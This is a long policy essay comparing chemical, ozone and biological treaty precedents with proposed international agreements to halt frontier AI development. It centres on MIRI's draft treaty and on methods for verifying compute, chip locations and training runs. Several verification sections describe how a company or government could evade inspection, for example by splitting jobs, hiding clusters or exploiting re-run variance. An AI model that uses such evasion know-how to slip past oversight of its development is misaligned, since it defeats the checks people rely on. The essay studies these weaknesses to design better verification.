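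In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the treaty. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a complete draft of about 210 pages in March 2001. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other work with dangerous microbes. A new agency would have visited some of the declared sites to check the declarations, and could have investigated at short notice if one country accused another of a violation. The host government would have had considerable control over what the visitors saw.

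On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said no amount of rewriting would make it acceptable. He argued that it would do little to catch or deter cheats. The same equipment can grow microbes for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a small laboratory could destroy the evidence before inspectors arrived. The United States also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on sensitive technology, which several developing countries wanted to loosen. Mahley also objected that the draft would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

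The American drug industry had lobbied against routine visits, though it was more willing to accept an investigation after a specific accusation. It had good reason to fear theft, because a drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe, and a visitor who took a few cells could grow more. A stolen AI model would be just as easy to reproduce.

But trade secrets were probably not the main reason the United States rejected the protocol. European governments also had large drug companies and still supported it. The US government had its own secrets to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada and copies of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research. Under the protocol, the United States might have had to explain such projects to other governments. Mahley's complaint that inspectors could not tell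 peaceful work from weapons work would have applied even if governments had owned every laboratory.

The convention still has no inspectors. Its parties set up a working group in 2022 to look at verification again. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with the help of an AI verification system.

Biology may be the closest of these fields to AI, because pathogens and AI models are both easy to copy, and research on either can be used for good or harm. Frontier AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because developers need enormous data centres to train it, while a biological weapons laboratory can fit in a few rooms.

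### What seems to have made the difference?

| Condition | Chemical weapons | CFCs | Biological weapons protocol | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | About 5,000 | Few producers, many users | Thousands of possible sites | Few very large ones, for now |
| What outsiders can measure | Chemicals in a plant | Gas in the air | Microbes, which are easy to destroy or regrow | Chips and electricity, but not copies of models |
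| Substitutes | Hardly needed | Available within a few years | Hardly needed | No close equivalent |
| Industry's position | Helped to write the rules | Opposed, then supportive | US drug companies opposed routine visits | Depends on the terms |
| Cost of staying outside | Lost chemical trade | Lost trade in CFCs | Little | Could include lost access to chips |

Treaty inspections seem to depend less on having few sites than on inspectors knowing what to look for and being able to measure it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) covers thousands of plants with about 200 inspections a year, and governments accept this as useful. With AI, inspectors could easily count chips but would find it harder to identify the work those chips do.

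Industry support depends partly on what a treaty requires. The American drug industry's trade association backed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had little effect on drug companies' products and protected their trade secrets, but it opposed routine visits under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. AI companies might likewise accept inspections of their data centres but fight a ban on more powerful models. DuPont did accept a ban on CFCs, but it expected to sell substitutes.

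AI negotiators could reproduce the penalty for staying outside the Montreal Protocol more easily than the other conditions. If the countries that control the chip supply chain joined an AI treaty, they could refuse to sell chips to countries that did not. The threat would weaken as China and others learned to make advanced chips themselves, whereas CFC producers outside the Protocol faced a market that kept shrinking.

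Three cases cannot prove a rule, and these three are hard to compare. The two successful treaties both dealt with measurable substances, penalized countries that did not join and eventually won industry's support, so we cannot tell which of these mattered most. The political circumstances also differed. Governments finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, when the Cold War had just ended and Washington and Moscow had already agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. The biological protocol reached its final stage under a new American administration that distrusted arms control treaties and announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty the same year. A different president might have accepted something close to Tóth's draft, and inspections of drug factories might now be as routine as those of chemical plants.

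## What would an AI treaty require of companies?

Under MIRI's draft agreement, OpenAI could keep selling its existing models but could not train their successors on anything like the same scale. It would also have to open its data centres to inspectors, and some of its researchers would have to stop their current work. The United States would impose these duties by law, as it did on chemical plants.

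*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of the draft, with notes on the precedents for its fifteen articles. Scher and colleagues think the halt on superintelligence may need to last for decades. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the system. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would supervise the agency, and either country could veto its decisions.

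Six of the articles would affect companies most:

| Subject | What the state promises | What the company must do | Closest nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (Article IV) | To ban the largest runs and report mid-sized ones | Stay under the limit and get approval for mid-sized runs | Limits on the size of nuclear tests |
| Existing chips (Article V) | To gather large clusters into declared sites | Register its chips and sometimes move them | START's declarations of missiles and their locations |
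| New chips (Article VI) | To have chips tracked from the factory onwards | Admit monitors and sell only with approval | Inspections at missile plants, nuclear export controls |
| Chip use (Article VII) | To accept continuous checks | Show what its chips are doing or switch them off | IAEA cameras and inspectors |
| Research (Article VIII) | To prohibit work that advances general-purpose AI | Stop banned projects and open others to review | None in a treaty; US secrecy law is the nearest |
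| Whistleblowers (Article X) | To prevent retaliation and offer asylum | Leave staff free to report violations | None in the NPT or its safeguards |

### Limits on training

Under Article IV, a company may train a model without permission if it uses less than 10²² FLOP of compute. It needs permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the government must forbid anything larger. Companies may keep using older models that exceeded the upper limit, but they may not spend more than 10²³ FLOP on a further round of training.

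These limits are low. Training GPT-4 took more than ten times as much compute as the draft would allow. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and estimates that a training run at the upper limit would cost around a million dollars. At the same price per FLOP, a run at the lower threshold would cost about $10,000.

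Governments that have used compute thresholds set them much higher and did not ban anything above them. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, calls that order the first real example of a compute threshold.

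Under the MIRI agreement, a company that wants to train a mid-sized model must hand over its code and an estimate of the compute it will use, and give the agency's staff supervised access to all its training data. It may use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. The agency can ask for copies of the model during training, and can order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. Inspectors may not take away data or storage devices.

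MIRI has made this procedure stricter since *Article IV*, an earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That version let a company go ahead if the agency had not replied within 30 days, unless the agency asked for more time. Under the newer text, a Chinese official could stop an American start-up from spending $10,000 on a model simply by not signing. Nuclear arms control never gave a rival government that much control over a private business, and the Soviet inspectors in Utah had no say in what Hercules made.

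The numerical limit itself has better precedents. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped US and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, to show that governments have accepted limits below what they already had. Both treaties, however, limited weapons that the governments themselves owned.

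Under Article II of the MIRI draft, the parties would assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence. A company could not defend itself by showing that it had only wanted a better customer-service chatbot, whereas chemical weapons law lets a company show that its stock is for a permitted use. The draft's rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove what a developer was trying to build, but it would also block harmless projects. The agency could therefore make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars, safety tests and the like, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objected.

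### How long would a banned training run take?

The limits on training and the rules on chips depend on each other, because the number of chips determines how quickly a developer can reach a given total of operations. In theory, an Nvidia H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The time a run takes is then:

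Time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, 1,000 chips would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen chips would take about 156 million seconds, or roughly five years.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's estimate for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
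| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 12 days |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 9–10 months | 79 years | 32 years |

MIRI's times are shorter because it assumes that developers will use an 8-bit format, which is about twice as fast, and will get 50% of the chip's theoretical speed. Switching to the 8-bit format would not get a company around the limit, because each 8-bit operation would count in full. But MIRI's figures make the threshold look weaker, since a group with 16 chips could reach the banned level in two years. MIRI says that such a long run would be unprecedented and "might be detected".

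### Moving the chips

A company would also have to start reporting its hardware above a limit of 16 chips. The book set the limit at half that number. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, raised it to 16 H100-equivalents, counting only computing power. The latest text also counts memory, so the rules cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to spread a forbidden run across many small clusters. A company could own two standard servers with eight H100s each, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under the agreement.

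Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. According to MIRI, one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. At the slower speed in the table, a home computer would therefore need more than two centuries to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the threshold would affect some universities, because MIRI compares it to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

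Under Article V, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster above the threshold and bring it into a declared site. Companies would supply the location, type and number of their chips, with serial numbers where possible, and the government would update this register at least every 90 days. Before a company moved any AI chips, its government would have to give 14 days' notice and get the agency's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until somebody certified their destruction, and a company could not sell the parts without permission.

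Companies would keep ownership of their chips. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally stay where it was if inspectors could secure and monitor it. The owner of a cluster of fewer than 1,000 would have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Governments could also buy chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use in return for compensation. The compensation would cover the hardware, but a frontier developer would lose more from the models it could no longer build.

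The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic by MIRI's own timetable. In an appendix to the draft, governments register the largest data centres on the first day but take up to two years to find all clusters of 16 to 100 chips. A government that followed this timetable would break the agreement by the fifth month. Negotiators could easily fix this by setting later deadlines for smaller clusters, which MIRI mentions as an option.

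START is a reasonable precedent for requiring declarations of location, and the IAEA's safeguards are a better precedent for rules that apply to companies. But the IAEA does not require a private fuel plant to move its uranium into a building shared with competitors.

### What chipmakers would have to do

Article VI would apply to Nvidia, TSMC and the makers of high-bandwidth memory. Monitors would follow each AI chip from the factory until it was installed at a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The agency would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year, so that no country could stockpile them and then leave the treaty.

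The draft would also affect companies that make ordinary chips. It defines an "advanced" chip as one made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That technology is more than a decade old, so the definition covers the processors in most phones and laptops. Members could trade these chips freely with each other but would need the agency's authorisation to sell them to non-members. If large countries stayed out, the agency would have to review an enormous volume of everyday trade.

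This article has the strongest nuclear precedent. The NPT already restricts nuclear exports, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, coordinates controls on related equipment. Chipmakers are used to similar controls because the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

### How better algorithms weaken the limits

A compute threshold counts the operations used to train a model, but the danger depends on what the model can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as developers find more efficient methods. If that continued for four years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

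The chip threshold would weaken at the same rate. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. After five years it would be 16 ÷ 3⁵, or about 0.07 of an H100, which is less computing power than a typical home computer has. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers or accept that the limit no longer worked. Scher and colleagues doubt such monitoring is possible, and think it would be wrong even if it were.

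Progress could also be much faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. In December 2025 MIRI published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis of how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models falls. At 60× per year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about a quarter of one chip within a year.

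The agency could lower the thresholds as methods improved, and in an emergency its director could lower them immediately, for 30 days. Companies would have to plan for limits that could drop at short notice. But the agency could not lower a threshold in time if it did not know about a better method, so MIRI also wants to stop people from looking for better methods.

### The ban on research

Article VIII restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers ways of training a model across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The agency would label each kind of restricted work either "banned" or "controlled", which means it could continue under review. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

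A ban on this research would end much of the work that AI companies' best-paid researchers do. It could also stop Nvidia from developing faster AI chips, which is the core of its business. Governments would have to stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned research as well as doing it, so companies could not avoid the ban by funding the work elsewhere. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to run chips in a third, all three governments would have to act. Each would also need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and penalise those who broke them. Some companies might have to accept American and Chinese auditors inside their offices.

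No nuclear treaty imposed anything like this on private research. Even under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, governments agree only to try to report some of it. Test-ban treaties come closest because they forbid a type of experiment, but that experiment is a nuclear explosion, which other countries can often detect and which companies had no plans to carry out.

MIRI's precedents come mostly from American secrecy law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also treated encryption software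 as a weapon under its export rules until 1996.

These laws show that a government can restrict what private researchers share. They are weaker evidence that it can stop the research itself, and weaker still that two rival governments could agree on what to restrict. The nuclear secrecy rules also began when the government controlled the whole field, whereas thousands of people in private companies already know how to improve AI.

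A more encouraging nuclear precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which several governments set up after the Soviet Union collapsed to keep former weapons scientists in peaceful work, so that they would not sell their skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and think that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Paying them to do something else would cost far less than a large data centre, though probably more per person than employing Soviet physicists did.

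### Protecting whistleblowers

Under Article X, a company could not dismiss, sue or blacklist anyone who in good faith reported a hidden data centre or a forbidden training run. The protection would also cover contractors, suppliers and relatives. Confidentiality agreements would not apply to such reports, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

The NPT and its safeguards contain no such protection. The United States admitted defectors and former Soviet scientists under special laws, but this was a national policy that the scientists' own governments had not agreed to. The promise would therefore be new, and would place little burden on companies that followed the rules. A government would find the promise harder to keep if the secret project were its own.

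### Other ways to reach companies

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a shorter treaty in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*. Its main rule would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. It also provides for whistleblower protections, emergency plans and talks on an international agency to enforce the cap. Companies would have the same main duty as under MIRI's Article IV. The treaty's short length would make it easier to negotiate, but the cap would limit AI capabilities less as algorithms improve, because companies could build more capable systems with the same compute.

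*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that national governments regulate companies directly. A new International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, checking each country's rules and enforcement against a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from countries that failed, and could also stop selling those countries AI chips. The model comes partly from civil aviation, where an international body audits how well governments oversee their airlines.

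Under this design, careful companies in a badly regulated country would lose their foreign customers just as careless companies would. They would then have a reason to lobby their own government for stricter rules, which reverses the usual commercial pressure. However, customs officers would have to identify which goods involved AI, and that could soon mean nearly all of them. The penalty would also be hard to apply to the countries that matter most, because few governments could afford to stop trading with the United States or China. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a company's military work.

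The third design, *Chips for Peace* by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI with other countries. They would also use controls on chips and cloud computing to prevent non-members from undercutting them. Companies that met the safety rules could continue to build more powerful models.

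O'Keefe's plan is closer to the bargain in the NPT than MIRI's, because it offers countries a useful technology in return for accepting controls. Companies would also find it much easier to accept. But it starts with a group of allies, so China could stay out and keep building AI, and American companies would cite that against any rule that slowed them down.

### Criticisms of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaks of sensitive information. They also concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign it. They argue that milder plans would not prevent superintelligence, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks.

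One criticism is that the limits would ban models that people already use safely. MIRI agrees that the frontier models of 2025 were not dangerous in the relevant sense, but argues that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous one would take. Its researchers compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, and say the right response is to brake. They also expected any agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time the same compute would produce more capable models. The argument is sound for anyone who believes the danger is real. Horowitz and Kahn consider superintelligence an unproven idea, so they would see only the drawbacks of the limits.

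The research ban is harder to defend, and Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They argue that the ban is unavoidable because limits on compute will fail if algorithms keep improving. That is persuasive, but companies would not know which projects were legal until the agency decided where application-specific research ends and general research begins. A better method for training a medical model, for example, might also work for a general one. The ban could also slow research on making AI safe, which often requires studying capable models. Some AI companies hope to use AI to do much of that research. Scher and colleagues reply that this might work but would be an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy.

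Others worry about giving governments so much power over computing and researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk but think the present course is worse, since a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people in charge of it. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and joint control by several countries. But the Executive Council would start with only two countries, so companies and citizens elsewhere would have little influence over the rules.

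The draft may also be too lenient. It leaves the world's AI chips in place, so a government that decided to cheat openly could start training at once. If the chips and the factories that make them were gone, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues kept the chips so people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to deter cheating.

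MIRI's draft agreement was designed to leave alone how companies use and sell the models they already have. That made more sense when the draft was written. In August 2025, MIRI saw no obvious sign that existing models could greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could focus more on training than on what finished models were doing. It warned that once AI could do a large part of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading developers' code and doing a growing share of their research. An agreement signed now would probably have to restrict how companies use and sell some of their existing models.

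## Can inspectors verify what AI companies do?

Inspectors could already count the chips in a declared data centre, but they could not yet prove to a suspicious foreign government what those chips had been computing. A treaty like MIRI's would need both checks, because it limits where companies keep their chips and how much training they do on them.

Verification also involves two separate jobs. The US government would have to check on OpenAI, and China would have to check on both OpenAI and the US government.

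### Checking a company and checking a state

The US government can demand records from an American company it suspects, make a licence conditional on cooperation, search premises with a warrant and prosecute executives who lie. Some of the evidence already exists. Cloud providers, which rent computing power to other businesses, record how many chips each customer uses and for how long so that they can bill them. Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring now. In one set of tests, software distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, although nobody was trying to fool it. A customer trying to hide a job could split it among several providers, none of which would see all of it.

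Governments have made little use of this advantage. Ansari writes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

China could not subpoena an American company. It would see only what the US government allowed, and that government might be helping the company cheat. A government can forge records, order staff to lie or put a secret data centre on a military base, and its intelligence services can tamper with monitoring equipment. A check that would catch a dishonest company may therefore miss cheating by a government. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey published by MIRI, treats well-funded governments as the main adversary.

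Ansari does not expect anyone to make hardware that a determined state cannot break into, and considers hardware that reveals tampering the realistic standard. An IAEA seal similarly shows that somebody has opened a container but does not stop them from opening it.

### What would inspectors have to establish?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for verifying what AI companies do. It draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. The plan separates computing that a company has reported (declared) from computing that it has not (undeclared).

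Suppose a company declares 50,000 chips and says it used them in July to answer customers' questions and train one permitted model. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work produced that model, and that the model has the properties the company claims, such as a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. They would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time in July. Finally, they would need some assurance that neither the company nor its government had another large collection of chips.

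Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. In principle, any one layer could verify compliance if governments built it in full, and several together would cover each other's gaps.

| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips record traces of their own work | Needs research; some old chips may need replacing | Governments may not trust the chip's supplier |
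| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development; some versions would fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate total computing, to see whether the declared work accounts for it | Needs research | Analysis requires separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Could start soon | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
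| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Could start soon | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use already | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The layers that could give precise answers are therefore the ones that do not work yet. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They describe the six layers as largely independent, but a single government that controlled the staff, the building and the electricity supply could attack several at once.

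### Finding data centres and counting chips

The largest data centres are hard to hide. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper against racing to build superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a project to build it would need construction so large that satellites could easily observe it. Infrared images can also show a data centre's heat, and electricity companies already meter large users.

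Smaller sites are harder to detect from their power use. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That is roughly what 120 American homes use. A thousand H100s, which could reach MIRI's upper training limit in about a month, would draw a little over a megawatt, no more than many factories. Power use alone also cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring it would raise false alarms.

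Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden buildings. Few companies make AI chips, so monitors can follow new chips from the factory. Tracking also works better when a developer spreads training across many sites, because no single site stands out from above. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site, install cameras and return to check that none had been removed. They could do this with existing technology, but they would need permission to enter the sites.

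The initial count of chips would be the hardest part, because companies bought millions of them before anyone was tracking them. If a country had the equivalent of five million H100s and its declaration missed 1% of them, the missing 50,000 could reach MIRI's upper limit in about 14 hours. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in South Africa, whose cooperation after it gave up its nuclear weapons helped the IAEA learn what it takes to verify that a country has no undeclared facilities. Inspectors would probably need the same kind of help with chips, including sales records from Nvidia and its distributors.

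### Reports from the chips themselves

Inspectors could check a chip's approximate location without visiting it. Servers in known places would send the chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip whose reply arrives within that time must be less than 150 kilometres away. The owner would reveal only a rough location. However, each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

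Chips could also report how much computing they have done. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that track its operations and power use, but engineers designed them to help find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari considers the counters too weak to rely on against an adversary.

A more secure design would scatter thousands of tiny circuits across the chip, each counting down an allowance of operations. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use less than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. The problem is how long on-chip controls would take to introduce. One estimate that Ansari cites is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. During those five and a half to eight years,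 more countries may learn to make advanced chips without such controls.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about fitting a separate security processor beside existing chips. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. But Ansari surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature.

### Limits on data links

A cruder method would restrict how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. To train a large model together, several groups must exchange enormous updates, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128-chip groups with fast internal connections and very slow connections between groups.

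Suppose each group has an outside link that carries one megabyte a second, enough for at least 100,000 words of text. A training run for a model with ten billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might have to send 20 gigabytes at every exchange between groups. Each exchange would take more than five hours over that link, and a conventional run needs many thousands of exchanges.

Inspectors would only have to check the cables and make sure nobody changed them, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think small modifications to existing equipment would be enough. But developers keep finding ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, which would weaken the method. The method also would not limit training inside a single group. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 128 H100s could reach MIRI's upper limit on their own in about seven and a half months, so inspectors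 would still need to know what each group was doing.

### Re-running samples of the work

Inspectors could check what AI companies do by rerunning some of their computing work. A company would divide its chips' work into segments and log the code, data and result for each one. Once the company could no longer change the log, inspectors would choose some segments at random, run them again and compare the results. If the company had trained a forbidden model and logged the work as customer service, the results would not match.

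A small sample can be surprisingly effective. If inspectors re-run a share *r* of all segments, and a forbidden job takes up *n* of them, then:

Probability that the job escapes = (1 − r)ⁿ

If inspectors sample 1% of segments, a forbidden job of 1,000 segments has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping detection (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while a job of 100 segments has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). The method is therefore much better at catching large violations than small ones. Inspectors can catch more small violations by checking a larger sample, but that takes more work.

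| Forbidden segments | Chance of escape, 1% sample | 1% sample, if re-runs expose only half of the forbidden segments they test | 3% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.007 | Practically zero |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

If one segment is one hour of computing on 1,000 H100s, a training run at MIRI's upper limit would take about 700 segments, and a 1% sample would miss it less than 0.1% of the time. Further training of an old model, at MIRI's limit for such training, would take about 70 segments, and a 1% sample would miss it about half the time.

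These figures depend on several assumptions, above all that the company has declared every chip. An undeclared chip has no log, so inspectors would learn nothing about it even if they re-ran all the declared work. The log must also account for all the time on the declared chips, and the company must not be able to predict which segments the inspectors will choose.

The first two columns of probabilities differ because re-runs may not always work. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, and a company could try to hide forbidden work within that variation. It might also design code and data to pass a partial re-run. Baker and colleagues list both among the problems researchers still have to solve.

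Repeating 1% of the work of 100,000 chips to check it would occupy about 1,000 chips. Those chips would have to be in a data centre that the company, its own government and the foreign government all trusted, because the company's code and models would pass through it. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

Cryptography might eventually make some re-runs unnecessary. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proofs add 70 to 95 times the usual computing cost. Proving a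 random 1% of its answers would almost double a company's computing costs, which might be tolerable. But FlashProve covers the running of finished models, not their training, and a proof about one model does not show what other chips were doing at the time.

### What people could reveal

Whistleblowers and interviews are the methods closest to ready, and Scher and Thiergart think they would probably work. Both methods can also reveal things that no sensor can detect, such as why a company bought certain equipment.

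A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose that each person who knows about a forbidden project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 20 people, there is an 82% chance that nobody reports it that year, but with 200 the chance is only 13%. This assumes that people decide independently, which is roughly true of employees who can resign and find another job. It is much less true if a government picks loyal staff and threatens the rest. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people in the 1970s and 1980s, and it stayed largely hidden until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

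This method therefore suits private companies better than state projects. An engineer at an American AI company could contact an American regulator with some legal protection, but an engineer who told Chinese inspectors about a secret US government project might be accused of spying.

More access for inspectors can also make up for missing technology. If nobody has a chip that reports what it computes, inspectors can visit more often, read the code, and watch and question the engineers. Scher and Thiergart rely on this when they conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do it very soon. But inspectors would then see much more of what a company wants to keep secret.

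### How much can a company afford to show?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals sign so few arms control treaties mainly because monitoring can reveal too much. It has to show that a state is complying without putting that state's security at risk. Inspectors who search a base for banned missiles may also learn where the permitted ones are and how to destroy them. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, no treaty is possible, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

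Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which Katzke and Futerman summarise, applies this to technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspection is easiest when inspectors can easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is not deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. General-purpose AI does badly on both counts. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed, but they are optimistic about a treaty limited to superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to look different from most civilian AI work, and suggest keeping it in separate data centres from military AI.

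That optimism is hard to reconcile with how companies work. A very large training run looks much the same whether the developer wants a better coding assistant or superintelligence, and the leading companies want both. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by banning all very large runs, but inspectors would then have to enter the data centres that ordinary business depends on.

Private ownership makes the trade-off worse in some ways. A government can decide to reveal its own secrets in return for a treaty, but an AI company holds secrets that belong to its shareholders and data that belongs to its customers. Inspectors may also come from a country whose companies compete with the one they are inspecting. Baker and colleagues warn that badly designed verification could leak sensitive information and hold back innovation.

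Private ownership makes inspection easier in some ways. Companies already publicise many of their largest sites, and a commercial data centre probably contains fewer military secrets than a government weapons laboratory. Coe and Vaynman's theory is about threats to a state's security, and losing a trade secret does not always threaten that security.

The most sensitive secret in AI is how to train better models, and it would be just as sensitive if states owned the companies. An inspector who learned a better training method could take it home in memory. The company would lose its advantage, and its country would lose some of its lead. The leak would also weaken the treaty, because others could use the method to build more powerful models with the same chips. Nuclear safeguards carried a similar risk with centrifuge designs, but a country that stole a design still had to build the machines.

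Arms-control inspections can reveal one fact while hiding the rest. Under New START, soldiers opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Confidential re-running and cryptographic proofs are attempts to do the same for computing. If they work, much of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off disappears. Until then, inspectors would have to see details that companies want to keep secret.

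### What happened when outsiders inspected Anthropic

Anthropic faced this trade-off when it invited METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

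METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

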